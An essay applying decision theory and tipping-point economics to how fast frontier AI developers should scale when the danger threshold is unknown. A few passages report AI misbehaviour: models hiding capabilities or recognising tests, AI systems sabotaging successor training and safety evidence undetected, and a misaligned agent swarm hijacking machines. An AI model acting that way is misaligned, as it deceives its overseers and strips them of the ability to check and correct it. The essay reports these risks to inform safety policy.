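# How fast to proceed when the location of a dangerous capability threshold is unknown

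## What is unknown, and a small example used throughout

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Each generation of their models can write longer programs, do more of a research project and work longer without supervision than the one before. Many of these abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can help design a drug may also be able to help design a pathogen. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe under the safeguards in place at the time. Nobody knows where this threshold is, but a developer that keeps training stronger models still has to decide how far to go and how fast.

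Companies began to write rules for this in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first scaling policy, a set of public commitments that tie further development or release to capability tests and safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and names laws in California, New York and the European Union that build on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. How much slowing is enough depends on how one acts when the location of the danger is unknown, and decision theorists have several rules for this that give different answers.

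### Three unknowns

A developer doesn't know where the danger threshold is. It also doesn't know exactly how capable its current model is or how quickly capability is rising.

The companies are fairly frank about not knowing where the threshold is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. An earlier version, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), listed worrying capabilities for which the exact threshold and the right safeguards were "not clear at present". Both statements are about where a written policy should set the threshold. It is even harder to know where the danger itself starts, because that also depends on what attackers attempt and how well defenders respond.

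The second unknown comes from measurement, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and tests can miss things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness (a model's recognizing that it is in a test) may be more common than it believes. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it reported substantial uncertainty about whether some models had passed its thresholds.

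The rate of progress changes, partly because AI systems now do some of the work of building AI systems. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese press account of the same risk report, relays Anthropic's estimate that by mid-July 2026 AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Two months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Even a change in the rate that sounds small can have a large effect. If progress normally multiplies some measure of capability by nine each year, doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, which multiplies the measure by 81, not 18.

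The first two unknowns can be treated as one, because the developer needs to know the distance between its current model and the danger threshold. Overestimating that distance by one level does the same harm whether the model is a level stronger than the tests showed or the threshold is a level lower than expected. Dividing the distance by the rate of progress gives the time left. With four levels to go and one level gained per quarter, the developer has a year; if the rate doubles, it has six months.

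### Danger threshold and policy threshold

Nobody can locate the danger threshold, so a scaling policy instead uses a policy threshold, the capability level that a company writes down as its trigger for stronger safeguards. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), development may go ahead if a model's capabilities are below the threshold or if adequate safety measures are in place. The paper distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds and explains that companies rely on the former because capability is easier to evaluate than risk. Regulators use training computation, which is even easier to measure, as a proxy for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that a US executive order set a reporting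 threshold at 10^26.

One of Anthropic's policy thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers automated research. A model reaches it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it plausibly helps to double the rate of AI progress. The second condition concerns pace, so a policy threshold need not be purely a capability level.

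The two kinds of threshold move for different reasons. A company can move a policy threshold by editing a document. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy versions that it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May "to better track the threat model of concern". That edit did not change the capability level at which a system could cause a catastrophe. Better safeguards can raise that level without any change to the policy's wording. For this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The chance depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrict their models.

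A model can therefore be past one threshold and short of the other. METR, which evaluates frontier models, describes a possible case in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This order is harmless, and it is how an early warning is supposed to work. In the harmful order, the danger threshold comes first, and the company passes it while its own policy still indicates no problem. Comparing companies doesn't help much in finding out which order holds, because their published thresholds have diverged too far for third parties to compare, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026).

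### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people still often conflate. Under risk, a person can list the possible outcomes and assign each a probability, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that an activity kills a participant. Under uncertainty, now called "Knightian uncertainty", the person can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) treats the two as ends of a continuum. Bounded uncertainty lies between them, where a person knows only that a probability is, say, between 10% and 20%. Ignorance is worse than any of these, because the person can't even list the outcomes.

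Many economists deny that Knight's distinction marks anything real. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. On this view, a developer that trains the next model has already assigned a probability to disaster, even if it doesn't say so. Sunstein answers that a choice can reveal a degree of belief without making the belief well founded. He sees no basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He also rejects treating all the possibilities as equally likely, because ignorance is no more a reason for equal odds than for any others.

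Sunstein also grants that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" and that most regulatory problems come with at least a rough range. The danger threshold looks like one of the harder cases, because there is no record of earlier crossings from which to estimate a frequency. Still, people who study AI models can usually say that some capability levels are safe, and perhaps that some locations for the threshold are more plausible than others. The decision rules differ largely in how much they rely on such judgments.

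Deep uncertainty is a wider notion from the study of long-term planning. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* names three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or may not agree on: the model of how the system works, the probabilities, and the value of the outcomes. Disagreement is the important addition to Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an executive is confident that the next model has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and a critic is confident that the chance is 30%. Neither faces Knightian uncertainty, but a government that has to act on both opinions faces deep uncertainty. Averaging the two numbers doesn't remove it, because the executive and the critic may also disagree about whether danger arrives at a sharp threshold and how many years of medical progress a given reduction in risk is worth.

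### Why crossing counts as irreversible

Not knowing where a threshold lies would matter much less if a developer could cross it, notice, and go back. Economists have studied the case where going back is impossible. In their models of tipping points, someone draws down a resource, such as groundwater or a forest, that collapses at an unknown level. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and adds random shocks to the resource. Drawing the reserves down to a new low yields income and shows either that the tipping point is lower still or that the system has just tipped. While reserves stay above their previous low, the owner runs no risk of tipping and learns nothing more about where the tipping point lies. After a collapse, only the value of the degraded resource remains.

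The same structure applies when capability replaces depletion. Levels that have proved safe stay safe, while new levels bring both danger and information. There are two differences, however. Economists in this tradition give the owner a known probability distribution for the tipping point, so the owner faces risk in Knight's sense. Also, some of the models that Décamps and colleagues review include a delay between an unnoticed crossing and the visible catastrophe. With such a delay, an uneventful month at a new level is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

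Anthropic's policy describes one way that crossing a dangerous AI capability threshold could be irreversible. AI systems that do much of the work inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. Anthropic worries about sabotage that leaves "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", and adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. Switching off the model afterwards would not undo the damage. In the most extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to undo it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a proposed treaty under which states would stop advancing toward superintelligence because they cannot tell when further progress would produce it. Wrongly refusing the treaty could lead to human extinction,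 while wrongly signing it could mean losing the economic, medical and military benefits of AI and falling behind nations that did not sign.

The second error, stopping too early, can also cause irreversible losses. Amodei recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a developer can usually resume after stopping too early, and may not get another chance to decide after crossing the danger threshold.

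### The example

A small example is used to compare the rules. A developer starts at capability level 0 and chooses a whole number of steps, x, from 0 to 9, each of which raises capability by one level. The danger threshold T has one of eight values: 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and so on up to 9.5. The halves ensure that no plan lands exactly on the threshold. The developer's payoff is x if x is below T and −L if x is above T, where L is the loss from crossing the threshold.

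The developer has ruled out every location below 2.5, so the known-safe range is levels up to 2. It knows nothing more about the eight remaining locations. This is a clear case of Knightian uncertainty, because the developer has a complete list of possibilities but no probabilities for them.

There are two cases for the loss. With L = 4, crossing costs as much as four safe steps are worth, which is bad but on the same scale as the benefits. With L = 100, it costs more than eleven times the most that the developer could ever gain. Here are the payoffs of three plans for every location of the danger threshold:

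| Plan | T = 2.5 | T = 3.5 | T = 4.5 | T = 5.5 | T = 6.5 | T = 7.5 | T = 8.5 | T = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 3 | −L | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 5 | −L | −L | −L | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The plan x = 2 yields the same amount wherever the threshold is. Compared with that plan, going to 3 adds one unit for seven of the eight possible threshold locations and causes disaster for the remaining one. Going to 5 adds three units for five of the locations and causes disaster for the other three.

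Five rules pick a plan from payoffs like these in different ways. Expected value assigns each location a probability, averages each plan's payoffs using those probabilities as weights, and picks the plan with the highest average. Maximin picks the plan with the best worst-case payoff. Minimax regret measures how far each plan falls short of the best plan for each possible T, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate of T and a result the developer requires, and prefers the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still deliver that result. Robust decision making, which is more a procedure than a formula, runs plans through many simulated futures, finds the conditions under which they fail, and revises them.

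The example is much simpler than the real decision. The developer commits to x once and learns nothing on the way, whereas the owner in the tipping-point models can watch each new low and adjust. The example leaves out new safeguards that could raise T, although making time for them is a large part of the case for slowing down. It also leaves out rivals, and Anthropic says it hasn't bound itself unconditionally because, if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Harm in the example comes all at once or not at all, while Amodei describes a more gradual increase. He says a misaligned swarm of AI agents might, within six to twelve months, take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with the scale of damage rising from there as capabilities grow.

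The largest omission is time. The number x is the level at which the developer stops, so a developer that reaches level 5 in six months receives the same payoff as one that takes six years.

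## When speed matters and when only the stopping point does

If the danger threshold is fixed and waiting brings the developer neither knowledge nor protection, pace has no effect on whether the developer crosses the threshold. With a threshold at 4.5, a developer that plans to stop at level 4 never crosses, while one that plans to stop at level 5 does, whether it advances one level a month or one a year. Going slowly delays the catastrophe, and people may value the extra years highly, but it also delays the benefits of every safe step.

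Economists who study tipping points also find that only the stopping point matters when a crossing is immediately apparent. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove a general form of a result that Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel obtained in 1994. The planner raises the level until the gain from one more unit no longer exceeds the chance that this unit crosses the threshold times the damage from crossing, and then stays there permanently. A planner that starts above that point should usually stay where it is, because its current level has proved safe.

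So anyone who argues for going slower, rather than for stopping lower, has to name something that changes with time.

### Late warning

One such thing is the warning itself, which may arrive some time after the crossing. A developer that keeps its pace until then goes past the threshold by

overshoot = pace × detection lag.

With a three-month lag, a developer taking one step a month is three steps past the threshold when it learns it has crossed, and a developer taking one step a quarter is one step past. Any time needed to halt training and withdraw models counts as part of the lag.

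The lag also determines how much a developer can conclude from an uneventful history. Suppose a developer has climbed to level 6 at one step a month and nothing has gone wrong. It can rule out only the thresholds it would have passed at least three months ago, which are those below level 3. At one step a quarter, it could rule out thresholds below level 5. The known-safe range trails the developer's current level by the same product of pace and lag.

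In the example, overshooting the threshold adds no harm, because the loss is L no matter how far past it the developer goes. Overshoot matters if the damage grows with capability, as Amodei expects, or if a developer that learns in time that it has crossed the threshold can still turn back.

Liski and Salanié model this second possibility. They imagine a skater on thin ice, for whom the first crack is the crossing and the break is the catastrophe. Between the two, the skater can head for the shore, and the closer the shore, the smaller the damage. Unlike a skater who hears the crack, their planner observes only the catastrophe, which follows the crossing after a random delay. The "legacy of the past" is their term for the probability, at any moment, that past steps have already set off a catastrophe that hasn't arrived yet.

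The legacy depends on when the developer climbed as well as how far. Suppose that the eight possible threshold locations in the example are equally likely and that the delay averages three months, with the same chance of ending in every month. Two developers start at level 2 and are both at level 5 a year later, with no catastrophe so far. One climbed in the first three months and the other in the last three. The probability that a catastrophe is on its way is about 2% for the early climber and 31% for the late one. Both ran a three in eight risk of crossing the threshold, but if the early climber had crossed it, the catastrophe would very probably have happened by now.

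What should a planner do about a high legacy? When the best plan is to climb and then stop, Liski and Salanié show that the stopping point satisfies

gain from one more unit = k × [(1 − p) × h × D + p × d].

Here p is the legacy, h is the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold if no earlier unit has, and D is the total damage from the catastrophe. The term d is the damage that one more unit adds to a catastrophe already on its way, and k is a discount for the delay. If retreating would barely reduce the damage, d is small, and a higher legacy lowers the expected damage that further climbing adds. The planner then takes what benefits it can while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism. In their simplest climate example, a high enough legacy makes it optimal to emit without limit, which is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

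If retreating does reduce the damage a lot, the planner should instead pull back at once, wait, and climb again as the legacy fades. One simulated pandemic starts with 230 infections (in the model's units) and some risk that the health system is already on course to collapse. The best policy in that case is a complete lockdown, which lasts longer when the legacy is higher. If no collapse comes, infections eventually return to 230.

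Which case fits AI depends on what a developer can still undo. If attackers are bypassing the safeguards on a public model, withdrawing the model may prevent most of the harm. If a model has already copied itself elsewhere or corrupted the training of its successors, retreating may achieve little. This seems to me the uncomfortable part of the theory, because it implies that the developers that didn't preserve a way to reverse course are the ones that should continue.

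Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, assume that retreat is impossible. Their stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere, only grows, and passing an unseen tipping point raises the rate of catastrophes from zero to a fixed positive number. In one numerical case, the decision-maker initially believes there is a 90% chance that the tipping point has already been passed. The best action starts at about 1.85, close to the 2 that someone who ignored the future would choose, because there is probably little left to protect. As time passes without a catastrophe, it becomes more likely that the tipping point still lies ahead, and the best action falls. A clean record is therefore a reason to slow down, whereas in the pandemic it was a reason to reopen. The two results are consistent because in both models a clean record moves the planner toward what it would do if it knew that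 it hadn't crossed the threshold.

Both models rely on known probabilities for the threshold and the delay, which AI developers lack. If irreversible sabotage generally goes unnoticed, as Anthropic expects, even a long period without observed sabotage may be little evidence about whether the capability levels already reached are safe. Decision-makers may also be biased in judging whether they have crossed the threshold. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) finds that caps on early actions can improve welfare when decision-makers have this bias.

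### A rising threshold

The danger threshold itself may also change with time. Suppose improving safeguards raise it by s levels a month from a starting position T₀, while the developer climbs v levels a month from level 0. After t months, the developer is still below the threshold if

vt < T₀ + st.

Suppose the threshold starts at level T₀ and rises s levels a month, while the developer starts at level 0 and climbs v levels a month. If v is no larger than s, the developer never reaches the threshold. If v is larger, the developer reaches it after T₀/(v − s) months. With T₀ = 4.5 and s = 0.5, a developer that climbs one level a month reaches the threshold after nine months, at level 9. At two levels a month, it does so after three months, at level 6. Pace therefore affects the level at which the developer crosses a rising threshold, though not a fixed one.

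A developer that wants to stop at some level x above T₀ gets there after x/v months, when the threshold has risen to T₀ + sx/v. It therefore needs

v < sx/(x − T₀).

The developer doesn't know T₀, but it can use 2.5, the lowest location it hasn't ruled out. With safeguards improving at s = 0.5, it must climb more slowly than 0.69 levels a month to reach level 9 safely, which takes more than 13 months. At that pace, going to 9 is safe for all eight possible locations, whereas with a fixed threshold it is safe for only one. If the threshold started at 2.5, a developer climbing one level a month would cross it after five months.

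All of this depends on s, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If s is zero, the basic result holds again. If attackers improve faster than defenders, s is negative.

It is also unclear how s changes as models get stronger. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay about views at OpenAI, argues that safety work has to keep pace with capabilities and will probably rely on the previous generation of AI systems. If so, a developer that stops at level 2 may soon run out of useful safety work and would do better to keep climbing slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that harms become harder to mitigate as a technology scales up. That favors doing the safety work before the climb.

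### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Time can also help without moving the threshold, if the developer uses it to find out where the threshold is. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish two ways to learn about a technology. Learning by doing means scaling the technology up to learn about its effects, at the risk of scaling up something dangerous that nobody can scale back down. Learning by waiting means keeping the scale the same and learning more as time passes, which delays the benefits.

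In the example, moving from level 2 to level 3 is learning by doing, because the developer finds out whether the threshold is at 2.5 by risking crossing it. Now suppose that half a year of study at level 2 could establish whether the threshold lies above 5. The developer would go to 5 if it does and stay at 2 if it doesn't. It would receive 5 for the five higher locations and 2 for the three lower ones, and it would never cross the threshold. Apart from the delay, this is at least as good as either always stopping at 2 or always stopping at 5, wherever the threshold is.

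Just waiting for something to go wrong can't achieve this. In the delay models, the longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely it is that the planner has already crossed the threshold, but the relative odds of the locations ahead stay the same. To learn about those, a developer has to investigate, for example by measuring how dangerous skills grew from one generation of models to the next or testing whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attack. A developer learns little about the next level from a pause in which nobody does this work.

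A fast developer can't always learn the same lessons sooner. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, some side effects can become visible only after enough time has passed, and new information can change how people interpret earlier signals. A developer that reached a high level quickly and one that spent a long time at a low level may each know things that the other doesn't. Scaling is also irreversible in the model, so holding back today preserves the option of staying low if bad news arrives tomorrow. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this to argue for a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn. The option to stay low is valuable only if the developer, or someone with authority over it, would stop on bad news.

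### Step hazard and state hazard

Waiting delays benefits, and it can also be dangerous. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan distinguishes step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained, from state hazard, the danger per month spent at a given capability. Training a model with unknown properties creates step hazard. Keeping a model in use creates state hazard, because it has a new chance to do harm every month. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard.

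Suppose each of nine levels carries a step hazard of 0.02 and each month carries a state hazard of 0.01. Climbing one level a month takes nine months, so the total hazard is 9 × 0.02 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.27. A total hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), or about 24% here. Climbing one level a quarter takes 27 months, which raises the total hazard to 0.45 and the probability to about 36%. The fixed threshold at the start of this section is the special case with only step hazard, so pace made no difference there.

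Gan calculates this for a scenario in which AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurement. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches development from 18 months to 30 by limiting the computing power for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers it by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. The supply of computing power keeps growing during that time, so the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model already in use by then is more dangerous.

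The benefit of the early pause depends on steps being no more dangerous when the developer takes them quickly. If haste makes steps more dangerous, the rush after a pause could add risk. This is the worry about an "overhang" of unused computing power.

### The argument that faster growth is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply the distinction to technology as a whole and conclude that the growth rate that minimizes existential risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In the fuller version of December 2024, they begin with state hazard alone, where the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology and the world passes through each level once. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and so halves the risk accumulated there.

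Two outcomes are then possible. If advanced technology eventually makes the world safe enough, faster progress gets there with less accumulated risk. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does no harm. Standing still eventually leads to catastrophe, because even a small constant yearly risk adds up without limit. Returning to the technology of 1924, they say, might lower the yearly risk, but it would largely mean repeating the past century's nuclear standoffs.

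In their model, risk first rises with growth and then falls. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk falls only if wealth raises the demand for safety enough and a planner acts on that demand.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 version of the theory, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he argued that consumption drives risk in that model, while in reality the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The 2024 version seems to meet this objection, because better technology raises the risk directly unless policy offsets it. But that version doesn't show that governments or competing companies would choose as the planner does.

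The result also applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together, which is a more serious limitation for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. Let the yearly hazard be the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where the division represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, total risk is finite and the world may survive when k is below 1, but total risk is infinite and survival is impossible when k is above 1. This is another form of the rising threshold. A company that accelerates AI while safeguards, laws and defenses keep their old pace is closer to the counterexample than to the main result.

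The argument is also weaker for step hazard, as *Book Review: Existential Risk and Growth* points out, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, developing it sooner doesn't change the odds. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the latest version of their paper about the case where haste makes steps more dangerous, so that the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace. Faster growth then adds step hazard, and the safest pace is finite, though still above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

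Suppose that moving at v levels a month causes a monthly hazard of 0.04v², on top of a state hazard of 0.01 a month. Dividing the total by v gives the hazard per level gained, 0.04v + 0.01/v. This is 0.05 at one level a month, falls to its minimum of 0.04 at half a level a month, and is back at 0.05 at a quarter of a level. A safest pace above zero is an argument against stopping forever, but it doesn't show whether the current pace is too slow or too fast. 2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely therefore doesn't follow from the theory.

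Another doubt, from a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that staying put might be better than hurrying over the peak if the risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, standing still for a thousand years carries a total risk of about 10%, which may well be less than the risk of crossing the peak. If the world must cross the peak eventually, waiting only adds to the total risk, unless the peak gets lower in the meantime.

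Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, combines the two effects. In the model, the risk of deploying a superintelligent system shrinks exponentially while people wait, and a constant background risk of extinction accumulates. Because of the background risk, it is always right to deploy eventually, however dangerous the system. If the deployment risk shrinks at a rate r and the background risk is b a year, people maximize their chance of survival by deploying when the deployment risk has fallen to b/(b + r). If the deployment risk starts at 20% and shrinks at 20% a year, the best wait is about 18 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year, and about four years with a background risk of 2% a year.

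In this calculation, nobody can reduce the background risk. But during an AI slowdown, some of the state hazard would come from models already in use, and a developer can reduce that part by restricting or withdrawing them while it waits.

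## Expected value: weighing every possible location of the threshold

Binder could calculate how long to wait because people in that model know the deployment risk, how fast it shrinks, and the background risk. Anyone who uses expected value needs numbers like these. In the example, they need a probability for each of the eight possible locations of the danger threshold.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the developer is at level x and hasn't crossed the threshold. Let h be the probability that the threshold lies between x and x + 1, given that it isn't lower. Staying put yields x. One more step yields x + 1 with probability 1 − h and −L with probability h, so the step raises the expected payoff if

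(1 − h)(x + 1) − hL > x,

which rearranges to

h < 1/(x + 1 + L).

The denominator is the total loss from crossing the threshold, because the developer suffers L and also loses the x + 1 it would otherwise have had. The step is worth taking if h times that loss is less than the one unit the step adds. This is Tsur and Zemel's result, applied to whole steps.

With equal odds, each location has a probability of 1/8, and the averages are as follows:

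| Plan | Probability of crossing | Expected value, L = 4 | Expected value, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 3 | 1/8 | 2.125 | −9.875 |
| x = 4 | 2/8 | 2 | −22 |
| x = 5 | 3/8 | 1.625 | −34.375 |
| x = 9 | 7/8 | −2.375 | −86.375 |

At L = 4, the developer should take three steps. The third step has a crossing probability of 1/8, just under the cutoff of 1/7. If the developer survives it, seven locations remain, so the fourth step has a crossing probability of 1/7, just over its cutoff of 1/8. At L = 100, the cutoff for the third step is 1/103, so the developer should stay at level 2.

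The rule tests only the next step, which is enough as long as h doesn't fall along the way. It can give the wrong answer when a dangerous step leads to a safe stretch. Suppose L = 4 and the threshold is at 2.5 with probability 20% and otherwise at 9.5. The third step fails the test, since 20% is more than 1/7. But going all the way to 9 carries no more risk than going to 3, and it has an expected value of 6.4, compared with 2 for staying at 2. In general, going from x to y with a total crossing probability of q raises the expected value if q is below (y − x)/(y + L).

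### How precise the probability has to be

At L = 100, the third step is worth taking if its crossing probability is under 1/103, or about 0.97%. Suppose one adviser puts that probability at 0.5% and another at 1.5%. Both think the step is very probably safe. But going to 3 has an expected value of 2.485 under the first estimate, so the developer should go, and 1.455 under the second, so the developer should stay.

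No current test can establish which adviser is right. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a crossing is below 1/103 would take about 300 repetitions of the step under the same conditions, all without a crossing. But a developer takes each step only once, and only a few generations of models have come before it. The developer's tests of dangerous skills and safeguards might well lower an estimate from 30% to 5%. The estimate would still have to fall by a further factor of five to change the answer, and that reduction would rest on judgment.

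If the loss is smaller, the probability estimate can be much rougher. At L = 4 the cutoff is 14%, and a developer can perhaps tell whether a risk is clearly above or below that. Expected value is therefore least reliable as a guide when the stakes are highest, unless the probability is far from the cutoff. For example, with equal odds, the risk at the third step is 12.5%, about thirteen times the cutoff at L = 100, so a developer who believes the risk is close to 12.5% doesn't need a precise estimate.

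### What survival shows

People often take an uneventful release as a reason to go further. Whether it is one depends on the probabilities they started with.

If the developer is sure that the threshold is at one of eight equally likely locations, each step it survives makes the next one more dangerous, because fewer locations remain. The probability of crossing the threshold rises from 1/8 to 1/7, then 1/6, and reaches 1/2 for the step to level 9.

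If every step has the same 10% chance of crossing the threshold, surviving earlier steps doesn't change the risk of the next one. At L = 4 the developer still stops at level 5, but only because it has more to lose by then.

If a developer doubts that there is much danger, each uneventful step gives it more reason to continue. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that each step has a 20% risk of crossing the threshold, and a 50% chance that no threshold is within reach. The step to level 3 then has a 10% chance of crossing. Each uneventful step makes the harmless view more likely, and by the step to level 9 the chance of crossing has fallen to about 4%. At L = 4, this developer should continue to level 9, while the developer with equal odds should stop at level 3, even though their estimates for the first new step were nearly the same.

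Two people can therefore watch the same release go well and draw opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Someone convinced that fully automated AI research must be dangerous, for example, resembles the first developer, while someone who wonders whether the whole worry is misplaced resembles the last. Even for the second person, a good record provides limited reassurance when the stakes are high. At L = 100, the crossing probability would fall below the cutoff only after fourteen uneventful steps, and the example has only seven. All of this also assumes that a crossing is visible immediately, without the delays discussed earlier.

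### Unknown tipping points in economics

Economists have worked on this problem for half a century. Décamps and colleagues trace it to Murray Kemp, who asked how to eat a cake of unknown size when any slice could be the last. Later authors studied the climate, groundwater that seawater can contaminate, and lakes that fertilizer can pollute. Like Kemp, they assumed that the probability of each possible limit was known.

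The best-known climate version is Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014). Its policymaker doesn't know which temperature triggers an abrupt, irreversible change in the climate system, and learns about it by watching how the climate responds in each period. In the simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Their later paper, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), includes several tipping points that interact. Together, these possible tipping points nearly double today's optimal tax and lower optimal peak warming by about 1°C. Delaying the optimal policy until mid-century costs nearly 150% more than it would without tipping points.

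These corrections to policy are moderate, probably because the losses are moderate too. In these models, the world continues after tipping and the policymaker adapts, so the loss is closer to L = 4 than to L = 100.

Wiskich (2019), in *The Optimal Carbon Tax with a Tipping Climate and Peak Temperature*, similarly assumes that every rise in temperature is equally likely to trigger the change. The optimal tax falls when people learn that tipping hasn't occurred. This is compatible with the example, where equal odds made each new step more dangerous than the last, because each safe step also leaves less risk on the way to a given destination. A developer at level 2 that plans to stop at 5 has a 3/8 chance of crossing the threshold. Once it has reached level 3 safely, that chance falls to 2/7, even though its next step is riskier than the previous one. A policy based on a planned peak takes both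 changes in risk into account.

In the model by Décamps and colleagues, the owner risks tipping only when reserves reach a new low, so the best policy depends only on the current reserves and the lowest level so far. When reserves are at their lowest level so far, the solution takes one of three forms. In the first, the owner lets reserves recover and extracts only what exceeds a certain boundary. In the second, the owner extracts a large amount at once, accepting the risk of tipping, and then follows the first policy. In the third, there is no best policy, only better and better ones in which the owner draws reserves down as fast as possible to find the tipping point.

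Rapid extraction in the last case depends on the owner being able to stop the moment the system tips. The owner would like to take everything down to some level at once, as long as that didn't cross the tipping point. Since it doesn't know where the tipping point is, it extracts very quickly but continuously instead. An AI developer that learns of a crossing months late can't stop when it happens, so this case isn't an argument for that developer to race.

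### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones brought expected value to AI. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year of running it raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile if

δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This is the stopping rule again, with extra growth as the gain and everyone's remaining life as the loss. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

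Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is worth 12% of consumption, more than the gain, and people should switch the AI off immediately. If δ is 1%, the loss is worth 6% and they should run it. Running it makes them richer, which makes life more valuable, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same well-being. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient γ of 2 instead of the 1 in logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. People then run the AI for four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

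Jones says that both values of δ are invented. Yet under logarithmic utility, the answer falls from 40 years to zero as δ rises from 1% to 1.67% (10% divided by 6). This is the same problem as with the two advisers, although Jones's model has a completely different subject.

The second model has a single, immediate risk, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. For a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 10%, the cutoff is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with γ = 2 and 1.9% with γ = 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two cutoffs only to 7.1% and 2.6%. With γ = 2, well-being can never rise more than a sixth above its current level, and ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway.

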